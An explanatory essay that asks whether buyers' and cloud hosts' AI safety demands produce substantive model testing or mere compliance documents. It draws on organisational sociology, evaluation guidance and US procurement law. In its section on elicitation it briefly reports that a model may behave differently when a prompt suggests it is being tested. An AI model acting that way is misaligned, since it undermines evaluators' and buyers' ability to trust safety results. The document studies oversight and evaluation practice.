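# Do procurement and hosting requirements produce real AI safety testing or only compliance documents?

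## What buyers can demand and what counts as real testing

Procurement requirements are the conditions a buyer sets for buying a product. Hosting requirements are the conditions a cloud company sets for offering another firm's product to its customers. Both can cover AI safety. A bank may ask the developer of a language model how it tested the model for leaks of customer data, a government department may ask for a report on the model's risks, and a cloud company may ask for both before it lists the model. These demands could lead someone to run a test that changes the model or stops its release, or they could lead the developer to write documents that satisfy the buyer without changing the model.

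Buyers find it hard to tell which of these has happened because they almost never watch a test. They receive a document and have to infer the work behind it, and months of experiments can produce much the same document as an afternoon of drafting. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that outsiders can rarely learn from public information what conditions a developer ran an evaluation under, whether its conclusions hold more widely, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. They doubt that more publication would solve this, since many of the details are confidential for good reason and take an expert to interpret. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, a guide for public agencies, opens with a similar complaint from the buyer's side, in which an agency has hundreds of pages from a vendor and still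 cannot tell which version of the model produced the results in them.

### Who does the asking

Cloud hosts are the first source of pressure. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each offer their customers a catalogue of models, including models built by other companies. If a host refuses to list a model or takes it down, the developer loses easy access to every customer who already has an account and a security approval with that host. A host is a buyer only in a loose sense, and because it earns money from the models it lists, it also loses revenue when it turns away a popular one.

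Enterprise customers, such as banks, hospitals and software firms, can refuse to buy or renew. A very large customer can insist on its own contract terms, while a small one usually accepts the developer's standard terms or doesn't buy.

Government buyers can withhold contracts, and a central purchasing body can give or deny vendors access to many agencies at once. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA) has this role for federal agencies. Some governments also have their own testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which few private customers could match.

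Several companies often handle a model before it reaches a user. The developer trains it, a cloud host runs it, a software company builds it into a product such as a tool for searching case files, and a reseller sells that tool to an agency. Each of them can alter the product. TAIRC gives the examples of a reseller that adds moderation controls and an integrator that adds its own retrieval or ranking. The host matters as well. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. One cause is quantisation, or storing the model's numbers at lower precision to save computing resources. The developer's test results therefore may not hold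 for the tool the agency uses.

The buyer's demand has to pass back through the supply chain to the model's developer. The agency's contract is with the reseller, which didn't train the model and may know no more about the tests than the agency does. Lawyers handle this with flow-down terms, which require a supplier to pass a condition on to its own suppliers.

### What an evaluation involves

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards before customers can use it. For example, a developer might test whether its new model could help a person with no laboratory training make a dangerous virus.

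The developer first chooses a hazard and describes it in a threat model, an account of who might do what and what stands in their way today. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that evaluators should name the harmful outcome, the actor, the resources that actor already has, and the bottleneck the model would weaken. For an untrained person, the bottleneck may be practical laboratory skill, since much of the written science is already in libraries.

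*Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes three common approaches to choosing test tasks. The cheapest is to run the new model on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or problems with a standard way of scoring) and compare it with an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A more demanding approach tests for the skills that experts regard as bottlenecks. The most expensive approach simulates a large part of the threat. The developer recruits novices, gives the model to some of them and only ordinary resources to the rest, and compares how many in each group succeed at a safe stand-in for the real procedure.

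The result of a safety test can depend on the task chosen. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are successes divided by failures, so if one person in five succeeded with the internet alone, a little over one in two would succeed with the model. CSIS also cites a trial in which 153 people did actual laboratory work, and the mid-2025 models made no significant difference to how many completed the multistage task. A buyer who saw only the first result would think the models more dangerous than a buyer who saw only the second.

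The third step is elicitation, or getting the model's best performance. Safety training teaches a model to refuse many questions about pathogens, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. The Frontier Model Forum lists keeping low-refusal versions for testing among good practices, because people with bad intentions can often get round refusals. Evaluators also try different prompts and tools. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells them to use roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for this tuning and the rest for the final score. It ranks failure to keep the two sets apart among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested, and researchers have no settled way to measure this when the model does not mention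 the test.

Then the developer compares the result with a threshold, ideally one that it fixed in advance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, collects such thresholds. Anthropic's, in the version quoted there, was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain and then deploy such weapons. Someone has to turn that phrase into a number, for example by measuring whether novices with the model still fall well short of trained experts on the key tasks. If they do, the developer concludes that the bottleneck remains. The Frontier Model Forum says that translating test scores into real-world risk is one of the most challenging parts of the work.

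In the last step, the developer decides whether to release the model, add safeguards and test again, restrict access to vetted users, or hold the model back. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, commits its signatories to decide whether to proceed based on whether the risks are acceptable.

This last step is the easiest to write down and the hardest for an outsider to confirm. METR counted twelve developers with published safety policies in December 2025. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, seven covered elicitation, and nine, including that of Elon Musk's xAI, gave conditions for halting a deployment. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which a panel of outside experts graded the companies, concluded that xAI had no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds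 to a decision about deployment. The two findings can both be right, because METR recorded what the policies contained and the index judged whether the thresholds would be binding. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, so a buyer who filed a copy of one of their policies in 2025 may have a pledge on file that the company has since withdrawn.

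### Four levels of response

A developer can respond to a safety demand at four levels. The table illustrates each level with an invented case in which a hospital group asks a developer, Corvane, whether its model gives dangerous advice about medicines.

| Level | What the developer does | Corvane's response |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Declares that it complies | Ticks "yes" beside "Do you test for unsafe medical advice?" |
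| Disclosure | Reports tests it has already done | Sends the results of 500 medication questions it ran before launch |
| Testing | Runs new tests because of the demand | Runs 300 further questions, written by the hospital's pharmacists, on the version the hospital will use |
| Gating | Accepts that a bad result delays, changes or stops the sale | Agrees to no launch above one dangerous answer in 100, scores four, and spends six weeks on a fix before a retest |

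The levels rank what the buyer's demand brought about, not the quality of the science. Corvane's 500 questions may be a better test than the pharmacists' 300, but they still count as disclosure because Corvane would have run them without the hospital's request. This distinction matters in practice because a developer with a large safety team can answer most buyers with results it already has.

A new test doesn't guarantee anything by itself, either. If Corvane had run the pharmacists' questions, scored four in 100 and launched on schedule, the hospital would have prompted a test that didn't change the product. Substantive testing here means looking for a real hazard and producing a result that can change the product or the decision to release, buy or host it. Compliance documentation is the policies, certificates, questionnaires and reports that a company produces to show that it meets a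 requirement. The two overlap, because a good test also ends in a report. Evidence of gating is scarcer than evidence of any other level, because a company can only promise to act on a bad result until it gets one and visibly responds.

### Who tested, and for what

It also matters who ran a test. The developer has the best access to the model and the most to gain from a pass. The buyer knows its own work but may have nobody on staff who can design an evaluation. A third party has less at stake, but Brundage and colleagues note that developers can still substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance for audits, put the best current practice at level one, and consider levels three and four not yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and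 at the highest they could rule out serious deception by the company. TAIRC observes that even an independent tester can pick the wrong measure or misunderstand the field.

A buyer also needs to know which hazard the test covered. In METR's comparison, Anthropic's policy covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber operations and the automation of AI research. The policy of Cohere, a developer that sells mainly to businesses, covered malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Both companies can truthfully say they assess their models for serious risks, but passing tests for one set of hazards is no evidence about the other. Government tests have the same limit. The business magazine Raconteur warns corporate buyers that the UK institute does not assess how a model will affect a particular organisation or industry.

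Buyers also have more reason to care about some hazards than others. A hospital faces direct consequences when its chatbot recommends the wrong dose. The harm from a biological attack would fall on everyone, so no single customer has much commercial reason to pay for testing whether a model could help with one. Purchasing pressure therefore probably works better for errors, leaks and outages than for catastrophic misuse, though government buyers may be an exception.

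### The usual paperwork

Most safety demands reach a developer as a request for one of a few standard items.

- A model card or system card is the developer's own published report on a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Coverage is patchy for newer products. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four AI agents in a research index came with a card of their own.
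- A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on a service company's controls over security and, where the company chooses, over matters such as confidentiality and privacy. It concerns how the company protects systems and data.
- An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a certification body found a company's management system for AI (its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews) in line with an international standard from 2023. The certificate covers the organisation and does not grade a model.
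- A FedRAMP authorization clears a cloud service for use by US federal agencies after a security assessment.
- A contract clause is a term that the buyer can enforce. It may give the buyer access for testing, notice when the model changes, or a right to suspend or end the service.

Of these documents, only the contract clause gives the buyer a remedy on its own, and the model card is the only one mainly about the model. TAIRC cautions agencies against treating a security authorization as evidence that a model is accurate or fair, because the assessors were evaluating security. It also notes that a file can become misleading without containing a false statement. This happens when the developer updates the model but the card in the file still describes the old version.

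Guidance on reading test reports is only beginning to appear. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its guidance for the people who run evaluations and left the interpretation of results out of scope. NIST, the US standards agency, does cover analysis and reporting in a draft guideline of January 2026. It asked procurement specialists, among others, to comment on the draft in an accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

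### Three views of what buyers get

One view is that buyers mostly get paperwork, because companies that depend on the same customers adopt the same outward forms (what sociologists call coercive isomorphism) while keeping their actual work separate from those forms (decoupling). A second view is that buyers can force real testing, because they control money and access and can write tests into the contract. A third view is that the same demand can produce either result, depending on whether anyone checks the developer's claims and whether a bad finding has consequences for the developer.

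## The case that buyers get paperwork: why dependent organizations come to look alike

The view that buyers mostly get paperwork comes from the sociology of organisations and predates commercial language models by decades. Its best-known source is the work of Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell. DiMaggio had studied performance venues in New England and Powell had studied book publishers, and both had seen a varied set of organisations settle into a few standard types (Harrison, 2024, *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*). DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that the state and the professions had replaced the competitive market as the main force behind bureaucratic structure. When managers each respond sensibly to that force, their organisations become more alike, whether or not the shared form makes them more effective.

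### Three pressures towards sameness

Coercive isomorphism is the process by which organisations become alike under pressure from those they depend on. The pressure can be formal, such as a law or contract, or informal, such as a funder's expectations. DiMaggio and Powell gave the examples of manufacturers that install pollution controls to meet environmental rules and charities that hire accountants to satisfy tax law. They also described neighbourhood groups that wanted to run themselves as participatory democracies but set up hierarchies because this helped them win support from hierarchical donor organisations.

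In mimetic isomorphism, organizations that are unsure what to do copy others. Japan's government in the late nineteenth century, for example, modelled its courts and police on those of France and its navy on Britain's. Normative isomorphism works through the professions, as people who took the same degrees and move between the same employers bring the same idea of good practice to each job.

One of their cases, the New York public television station WNET, faced all three pressures. It relied on government money that the Reagan administration had cut, and according to Harrison it wanted to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Consultants advised it to replace its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure. In the 1983 paper, DiMaggio and Powell reported that the executives doubted the new structure was more efficient, and that some services were now duplicated.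 The executives went ahead because they expected the change to impress the companies the station dealt with.

In a later lecture, *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell (2023) limits the theory to settings where competition rarely eliminates weak performers. Where competition is fierce and weak performers fail, that alone makes organisations in the same niche grow alike. For the theory to apply, organisations must also belong to a well-structured field, and they must either share a source of regulation, be unsure what counts as success, or employ professionals who are subject to certification or trying to establish their field.

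These conditions apply more to AI developers' safety testing than to their products. Customers notice quickly when a rival's model writes better code, and some switch. Very few would notice that the rival had run a better test of whether its model helps people make pathogens, so the market does little to weed out developers with poor tests.

### What the theory predicts for AI developers

DiMaggio and Powell also drew up hypotheses about which organisations will converge most, and several of them bear on purchasing.

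The more one organisation depends on another, the more it should come to resemble it. A small developer that earns most of its income from one bank should acquire some of the bank's habits, such as a risk committee, an approvals process and a vocabulary of "controls". A developer with a million small customers should resemble them much less. Cohere fits the prediction loosely, since its safety policy covers things that worry its business customers, such as insecure code. But this is weak evidence, because a company that sells coding tools to banks has good reason to test for insecure code even if no bank asks.

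Convergence should also be stronger when a whole field draws its resources from one source or a few similar ones. AI developers reach many business customers through three large cloud catalogues and can reach US federal agencies through the GSA. If any of these issued a standard form, most of the industry would receive it at once. Other enterprise customers are numerous and separate, so their demands should produce less uniform answers unless they adopt a common questionnaire.

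Dealings with the state should have a similar effect, because agencies work by formal rules and expect written proof that suppliers have followed them. If the hypothesis is right, developers with government contracts will keep more uniform files than those without, and when the contract rules change, every contractor's files will change within about a year.

When nobody is sure which methods achieve a goal, organisations can be expected to copy others that look successful. This is likely to apply to AI testing, because even the large developers find it hard to translate test scores into real-world risk. A newcomer that needs a safety policy will probably start from the headings and thresholds in a leader's policy, before anyone has shown that those thresholds are set correctly. A METR report describes the elements that twelve policies share. Copying could explain these similarities, but developers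 who face the same hazards could also reach the same answers independently. A developer that had adopted a threshold with no relevance to its own models or customers would be better evidence of copying.

Shared training and trade associations should also make developers more alike. The large developers already meet in the Frontier Model Forum, and safety researchers move between them. The theory supports the sceptic less here, because researchers who change jobs can take real skill with them as well as a template. Powell now criticizes his own paper for, among other things, not explaining what happens when the three processes work against each other. An example would be a safety team that wants to publish an awkward result in a company whose sales team wants a clean form.

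All of these hypotheses are about organisations becoming alike, which they can do while still doing good work. Pollution controls were one of DiMaggio and Powell's own examples of coercion, and a filter on a factory chimney removes soot whatever the manufacturer's motive for fitting it. If a cloud host required a demanding test and every developer ran it, the developers would have become more alike, as the theory predicts, and the buyers would have got real testing. To argue that the shared practice is empty, the sceptic has to explain why an organisation's structure would not match the work it does.

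### Formal structure as ceremony

Two Stanford sociologists, Meyer and Rowan, had offered that explanation a few years earlier in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They separated an organisation's formal structure (its departments, positions, policies and programmes) from what its people do all day. Formal structure, they argued, often reflects beliefs in the wider society about what a proper organisation has. They called these beliefs myths because people take them for granted without checking them against results. An organisation that adopts the expected structure gains legitimacy, which brings money and a better chance of survival regardless of how well it does its work.

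Some of Meyer and Rowan's examples come close to procurement. Companies commission econometric analyses that perhaps nobody reads or believes, because the analyses make a plan look sound to investors and customers, including the US Defense Department. If the plan fails, managers can point to the analysis to show that they were prudent. Meyer and Rowan added that a large defence contractor may get paid for following agreed procedures even when the product doesn't work. A published safety framework could similarly reassure an AI developer's customers before a sale and, after an accident, serve as evidence that the developer followed a recognised process.

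On this account, organisations keep their formal structure separate from their work because linking the two would be embarrassing. General rules fit particular situations badly, and close inspection would create a record of every misfit. Managers therefore delegate the work to professionals and don't interfere, and inspection becomes a ceremony. They also state goals as activities rather than results. A hospital's goal, for example, becomes treating patients, so its cure rate goes unexamined. The resulting gap between the structure an organisation displays and what it does is called decoupling.

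An AI developer might report 500 hours of red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find harmful outputs or ways around its safeguards. That figure measures only activity. To judge the model, a buyer would need to know how many attacks succeeded and how many of those still worked when the model was released.

Meyer and Rowan argued that accrediting bodies, boards and government agencies also avoid looking closely at the organisations they oversee, because accepting a credential at face value gives them a steadier relationship than inspecting would. A purchasing official has similar reasons to leave a model card unquestioned. If she asks for the raw results and finds a problem, she has to delay a tool that her colleagues are waiting for, and explain why.

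The paper implies a testable prediction that organisations in a decoupled industry should have similar formal structures but quite varied practice. The published record on AI developers somewhat fits this prediction. Most of the policies that METR compared gave conditions for halting a deployment, but the Future of Life Institute's graders found that at least one company, xAI, had no procedure for acting on a breach. Varied practice also means that some companies may be doing what their policies describe, and a buyer would want to know which ones.

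Sceptics sometimes go further than Meyer and Rowan, who took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society badly overall. They denied that the confidence and good faith in such organisations are fraudulent, and thought that staff who commit themselves to the official picture often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Their theory therefore gives a buyer reason to doubt that a safety policy describes what happens at the company, but not to assume that its safety staff are idle or insincere.

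### A policy that nobody follows and a policy that misses its goal

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy faithfully, but it doesn't serve the policy's goal by doing so.

Corvane, the invented developer whose model gives advice about medicines, can illustrate both. Suppose Corvane promises in its policy to test every new version for dangerous advice. Over a summer it ships three updates and tests only one, while the hospital's file still contains the promise. This is a gap between policy and practice, and comparing the release dates with the test dates would reveal it.

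Now suppose that Corvane tests all three updates with 500 multiple-choice questions from a pharmacy exam, and the model does well each time. Patients, however, write things like "took 2 of the white ones and still sore, can I have more", and the exam score is weak evidence of how the model answers them. Corvane has kept its promise in full, but the hospital is no safer. Comparing dates won't reveal this, so someone has to check whether the test measures the hazard.

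Real evaluations carry the same risk. A developer could test a model that refuses most questions about pathogens, or measure whether novices can write a protocol when the real obstacle is laboratory skill. It could run either test carefully and on schedule, report the result honestly, and still not learn how much the model would help an attacker.

Bromley and Powell argued that the gap between means and ends had become more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice, as outside pressure pushed organisations to do what their policies said. A buyer that gets stricter about whether tests took place may therefore receive more tests that don't serve their purpose. Even gating, where a bad result delays or stops a sale, doesn't remove the problem, because the sale can depend on a score that has no bearing on the harm.

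They also listed three consequences of continuing to monitor work whose link to the goal is unclear: internal structures grow more complex, reform never ends, and resources shift away from the core task. In an AI company, that could mean a growing compliance team, a safety policy under constant revision, and researchers who spend their weeks answering questionnaires instead of attacking the model.

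### Evidence from AI companies

Few of the ideas in this literature came from studying AI developers. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, comes nearest to finding the same patterns there. It is a study of technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. The workers described policies, practices and outcomes that did not match one another. They struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches. Ethics was also hard to express in the metrics their employers rewarded, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Workers who raised concerns often put their careers at some risk.

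Johnson's *The Responsible AI Cage*, an issue of a newsletter on technology and society, applies DiMaggio and Powell directly. It describes ethics frameworks, advisory boards and statements of principles as signs of membership in the set of organisations that take AI seriously. Johnson suspects that their effect on decisions is secondary, though he calls this impression anecdotal. He also gives an example of coercion by funders: charitable grants require reformers to use AI in government work, so nobody asks whether it suits the problem.

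Both works offer thin support for a claim about safety testing, because they deal with ethics programmes and principles, whose success is hard to define, and neither covers dangerous-capability tests or demands from customers. Testing whether a model can write working malware gives a clearer result than a commitment to fairness does, and a clear result is harder to ignore in the decision it is meant to inform. For now, the sceptical case about AI procurement rests mostly on analogy with schools, employers and other kinds of company.

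### When the checker inspects the system

Sending in an auditor may not close the gap. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, explained why in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits had spread through British public life, into hospitals, universities and environmental management. Auditors couldn't examine all the work in a large organisation, so they examined its systems for controlling the work, which Power called the control of control. Such an auditor checks whether a hospital has a procedure for reviewing surgical deaths, and can give a good report without learning whether too many patients die.

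The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate works on this principle, since it covers a company's management system and not its models. Studies of older ISO certificates and factory audits partly show how often such checks match real performance.

Besides decoupling, Power saw a second danger, colonisation, in which the audit changes the work itself to make it easier to audit. A fixed benchmark is easier to audit than open-ended red teaming because it produces a number, a date and a log, while two weeks of red teaming may produce a strange conversation with the model and an argument about what it means. A safety team that has to satisfy auditors every quarter may drift towards the benchmark, even if its members think red teaming finds more problems.

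Financial auditing, where Power began, shows one limit of this criticism. International auditing standards don't let an auditor rely on controls alone. For every material class of transactions, the auditor must also check actual figures (called "substantive procedures"), for example by tracing a sample of invoices or asking a customer to confirm a debt. An AI auditor could work the same way by rerunning a sample of the developer's tests. Power's argument is a good reason to ask whether an audit includes that step, but not to give up on audits.

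Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, studied what happens when the outsider is a court. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written rules and grievance procedures, which came to look like compliance. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Judges at first only mentioned such structures, then treated them as relevant evidence, and finally, in some cases, inferred fair treatment from a structure's existence without asking whether it worked. This deference grew over the period and was most likely when the plaintiff had little power and when the legal theory required the judge to rule on something about the organisation that the judge couldn't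 observe.

Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations subject to a law end up supplying its content. AI safety has the same starting conditions. Buyers ask for "adequate testing" or "appropriate safeguards", nobody has settled what those phrases require, and developers have already written the most detailed documents on the subject. If buyers then define adequate testing as having a document of that kind, the industry will have written the standard it is judged by. Meyer and Rowan noticed that car makers similarly tried to shape the legal standards for an adequate car.

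The comparison with courts is imperfect, because a judge has to decide a case on the evidence the parties bring, while a buyer can ask for a new test before signing. Edelman's team also measured what judges inferred, not whether the employers discriminated, so some of the grievance procedures that judges accepted without question may have worked well.

### The argument step by step

Put together, the sceptical case runs as follows.

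1. AI developers depend on their buyers, so they have to respond to buyers' safety demands.
2. Buyers cannot observe how good a developer's testing is.
3. A document costs less to produce than a test.
4. Developers will therefore meet the demands with documents.

Dependence varies a great deal. A developer with thousands of customers can easily lose one hospital, and a customer that has built its products on a particular model may need the developer more than the developer needs it. Christine Oliver's *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991) criticised theorists for assuming that organisations simply give in to outside demands. It set out five responses, from the most passive to the most active. An organisation can acquiesce, compromise, avoid the demand, defy it, or try to manipulate its source. A developer asked by a hospital to run a test might, respectively, run it, offer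 to run half of it, send a policy that doesn't change its work, decline the contract, or join the committee that writes the hospital's standard.

Paperwork that hides unchanged practice is one form of avoidance in Oliver's scheme, so the sceptical view covers only one of the responses she describes. She expected more resistance when an organisation depends little on the party making the demand, when different parties want incompatible things, and when the demand conflicts with the organisation's own goals. A developer faces incompatible demands if one customer says its model refuses too many medical questions and another says it answers too many.

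Strong dependence doesn't support the sceptic's case either. A developer desperate to keep a customer will run a real test if the customer can tell it from a document, and will otherwise just send the document. Whether buyers get real testing therefore depends mostly on what they can observe.

Meyer and Rowan placed organisations on a scale according to how easily outsiders can judge their output. Customers and governments can inspect each car and discredit a bad one, but a high school graduate is much harder to discredit. A language model's place on the scale depends on the hazard. A hospital can type 300 medication questions into the model and have its pharmacists mark the answers, with no help from the developer. It has no comparable way to find out whether the model would help someone produce a virus, since that would take specialists, a version of the model with its refusals reduced,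 and perhaps a laboratory. The premise that buyers can't observe quality is therefore close to true of catastrophic misuse for nearly every private customer, but it is often false of ordinary errors, and buyers who know nothing about a model's mistakes may not have looked for them.

For a single customer, paperwork is usually cheaper than testing. An employee can complete a questionnaire in an afternoon, while a trial with dozens of novices takes months. But one test can serve many customers. If a test costs Corvane $200,000 and the company has 1,000 business customers, that is $200 per customer, perhaps less than the cost of the staff time needed to answer one customer's own form. The advantage shrinks if every customer wants different questions put to a different version of the model. It is largest when many buyers ask for the same thing, which is also when the theory expects the most uniform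 response, so the similarity that sceptics regard as a warning sign can make a serious test affordable.

Many developers also test without being asked, because a model that embarrasses them at launch costs them money. When a buyer then requests documentation, they disclose tests they have already run. The document has more substance than sceptics expect, but the buyer's request hasn't caused any new testing.

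Even if the premises hold, the conclusion describes a tendency. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some of these gaps were deliberate, while others emerged from local responses that no one coordinated across the firm. Buyers need different remedies for the two. A developer that deceives on purpose will work around a tighter questionnaire, but one whose policy and testing teams have never met might improve as soon as a customer asks a question that both teams have to answer.

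Structures adopted for show can also come into real use once people work in them. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik followed a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formal budgeting procedure largely for show. To staff the procedure, the agency hired people who believed in it, and as their influence grew, the agency began to use it to set budgets. An AI developer that adds a safety evaluator to satisfy customers may likewise hire someone who wants to run evaluations.

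*Best Practices or Best Guesses* (Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, 2006) has better data on the field Edelman studied. It tracked the workforces of 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and compared what happened after employers adopted various diversity measures. Diversity training and diversity ratings for managers did least to raise the share of women and Black employees in management. Making someone responsible for diversity, such as a dedicated staff member or a task force, produced the broadest gains and made the other measures work better. Some programmes also had stronger effects at government contractors subject to federal affirmative-action rules, which typically lead an employer to put a particular manager in charge of compliance.

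## The case that buyers can force real testing: contracts as leverage

The stronger results at federal contractors fit a different view of purchasing, in which a customer with enough business to offer can change what its suppliers do. In *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean for procurement law at George Washington University, applies this view to AI. She starts with the puzzling response to an executive order President Trump signed in 2026, which invites developers to give the government early access to powerful models for testing. The order rules out a mandatory licence, but OpenAI said within days that it would take part, and Anthropic praised the order.

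Tillipman's explanation is partly that the companies will help write the terms, and that a voluntary scheme is their best argument against a compulsory one. She also points out that the large developers already sell to the federal government and want to sell more. The government is the largest buyer, writes the purchasing rules and decides who may sell to its agencies, so it can make participation a condition of sale even without the power to license models. Tillipman doesn't expect suppliers to accept every term. They lobby and sue, and the final order gave the government 30 days of access, down from 90 in the draft, but they rarely give up the government as a customer.

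### From preference to requirement

Tillipman describes three ways a preference for tested models could become a requirement. One is a statute like Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Congress has passed nothing similar for frontier AI, and she thinks it may never do so.

A president can get much of the same effect through the executive branch. After an executive order, the Office of Management and Budget sends agencies a memo. Officials then amend the purchasing regulations or authorise deviations from them, which allow new terms in contracts before the regulations change. This has already happened with an order against "woke AI". The budget office issued a memo on "Unbiased AI Principles", and the Department of Energy then told its contracting officers to insert a matching clause and to treat compliance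 as "material" to award and payment, with termination as a possible penalty. That clause concerns political neutrality, but officials could introduce a testing requirement the same way.

The informal route needs no government-wide rule. An agency can make participation in government testing one of its criteria for judging bids, or a contracting officer can consider it when deciding whether a company is a responsible supplier. This route has the least formal authority and is the hardest for outsiders to see.

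In any of these cases the preference can be a floor, which a bidder must meet to be eligible, or a scoring advantage, which Tillipman calls a discriminator. Suppose an agency marks bids out of 100 and reserves ten points for developers that take part in government testing. Corvane, the invented developer from the hospital example, earns 80 of the other 90 points but doesn't take part. A rival earns 74, takes part, and wins 84 to 80. Testing is still voluntary for Corvane, but it will probably sign up before the next competition.

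Tillipman thinks the scoring advantage is often more powerful at first because it changes behaviour before anyone announces a mandate. Once most bidders take part, an agency can make participation a minimum requirement and exclude hardly anyone. She cites federal cloud security and defence cybersecurity rules as requirements that became stricter in stages. However, the pressure depends on how much weight the agency gives participation. If it had earned the rival only two points, Corvane would have won without participating.

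### Developers that never sign a government contract

Flow-down terms can apply federal requirements to developers that sell to agencies only through other companies. The Energy Department's clause, for example, binds subcontractors at every tier. If a consultancy sold an agency a tool that ran on Corvane's model, the consultancy's contract with Corvane could include such a requirement.

Contractors also have reasons to pass conditions on to their suppliers. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false claims for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share. The consultancy may be liable if it certifies that its tool meets the contract's terms when Corvane's model doesn't. Liability requires that the consultancy knew of the problem or recklessly ignored it, and that the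 falsehood was material, meaning that it mattered to the government's decision to pay. An agency can strengthen such a case by labeling a term "material" in advance, although courts don't treat the label as decisive.

According to Tillipman, this exposure encourages contractors to ask AI suppliers for incident reports, records of a model's origin, cooperation with audits, separation of data and limits on training with government data. None of these is a safety test, though cooperation with an audit may lead to one.

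A case under California's false claims law shows how a promise to test can become expensive. In its winning bid for the state parks department's campsite booking website, the contractor Conduent said it would build and test the site to accessibility standards that included Section 508, according to Perkins Coie's *Web Accessibility Suit Alleging False Claims Act Violations Survives in California Court*. Bryan Bashin, a blind camping enthusiast, sued Conduent and its subcontractor, alleging that the site did not meet the contract's requirements. The court refused to dismiss the suit, and in 2023 a judge approved a settlement worth more than $2 million, according to Relman Colfax, the law firm that represented Bashin.

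Bashin could discover the problem by trying to book a campsite, but no ordinary user would discover that a developer had skipped testing whether its model could help with biological weapons. A lawsuit over a skipped test would probably have to begin with an employee. False claims law punishes untrue statements, so it also gives a cautious supplier a reason to promise less. If Corvane promises only to maintain "a documented evaluation process", it can meet that obligation by producing a document.

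### Why agencies would rely on a central tester

Most agencies can't examine a frontier model themselves. Tillipman says their purchasing teams generally lack the expertise, test environments and classified threat information needed to judge a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Agencies also don't want to be responsible for choosing the model behind a major incident. She therefore expects them to rely on a central government assessment, because both the developer and the buyer could point to their participation if something went wrong. In a step toward this, the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed in March 2026 to support evaluations for USAi, the GSA platform where agencies try out and adopt AI.

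Like the managers Meyer and Rowan describe, an official who wants protection from blame needs evidence that someone tested the model, but may not care how good the testing was.

Tillipman argues that purchasing power will get developers to take part in government testing, but whether the tests will be good is a separate question. Participation under the order is more than paperwork, since people outside the company get access to the model itself. But the assessment ends in a decision on whether the model has crossed a classified capability threshold, and Tillipman stresses that the resulting label marks a risk and isn't a seal of approval. An agency that awards ten points for participation would award them whether the model's results were alarming or reassuring.

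Tillipman also criticizes the process she describes. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and developers have no right under the order to challenge a designation that costs them sales. She accepts that test questions must stay secret so that developers can't game them, but she objects to keeping the standard secret. She proposes a published method, accredited independent assessors and a confidential annex for classified threats. Without something like this, outsiders can't tell an excellent government test from a weak one.

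### What happened with accessibility

Section 508 offers 25 years of evidence on both claims. Congress strengthened it in 1998, and it became enforceable in June 2001. In an early report, the US Department of Justice said the law gives manufacturers an "enormous financial incentive" to design accessible products without directly regulating the technology industry. The department asserted that accessible technology was already spreading as a result.

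Some purchases did change. In its first year under the rule, the Social Security Administration needed 100 high-speed copiers and had narrowed the choice to two types. One had Braille labels and was low enough for someone in a wheelchair to use. Officials bought that one, although it cost $695 more per machine, or $69,500 more for all 100, according to Government Executive's *Access Granted* (2002).

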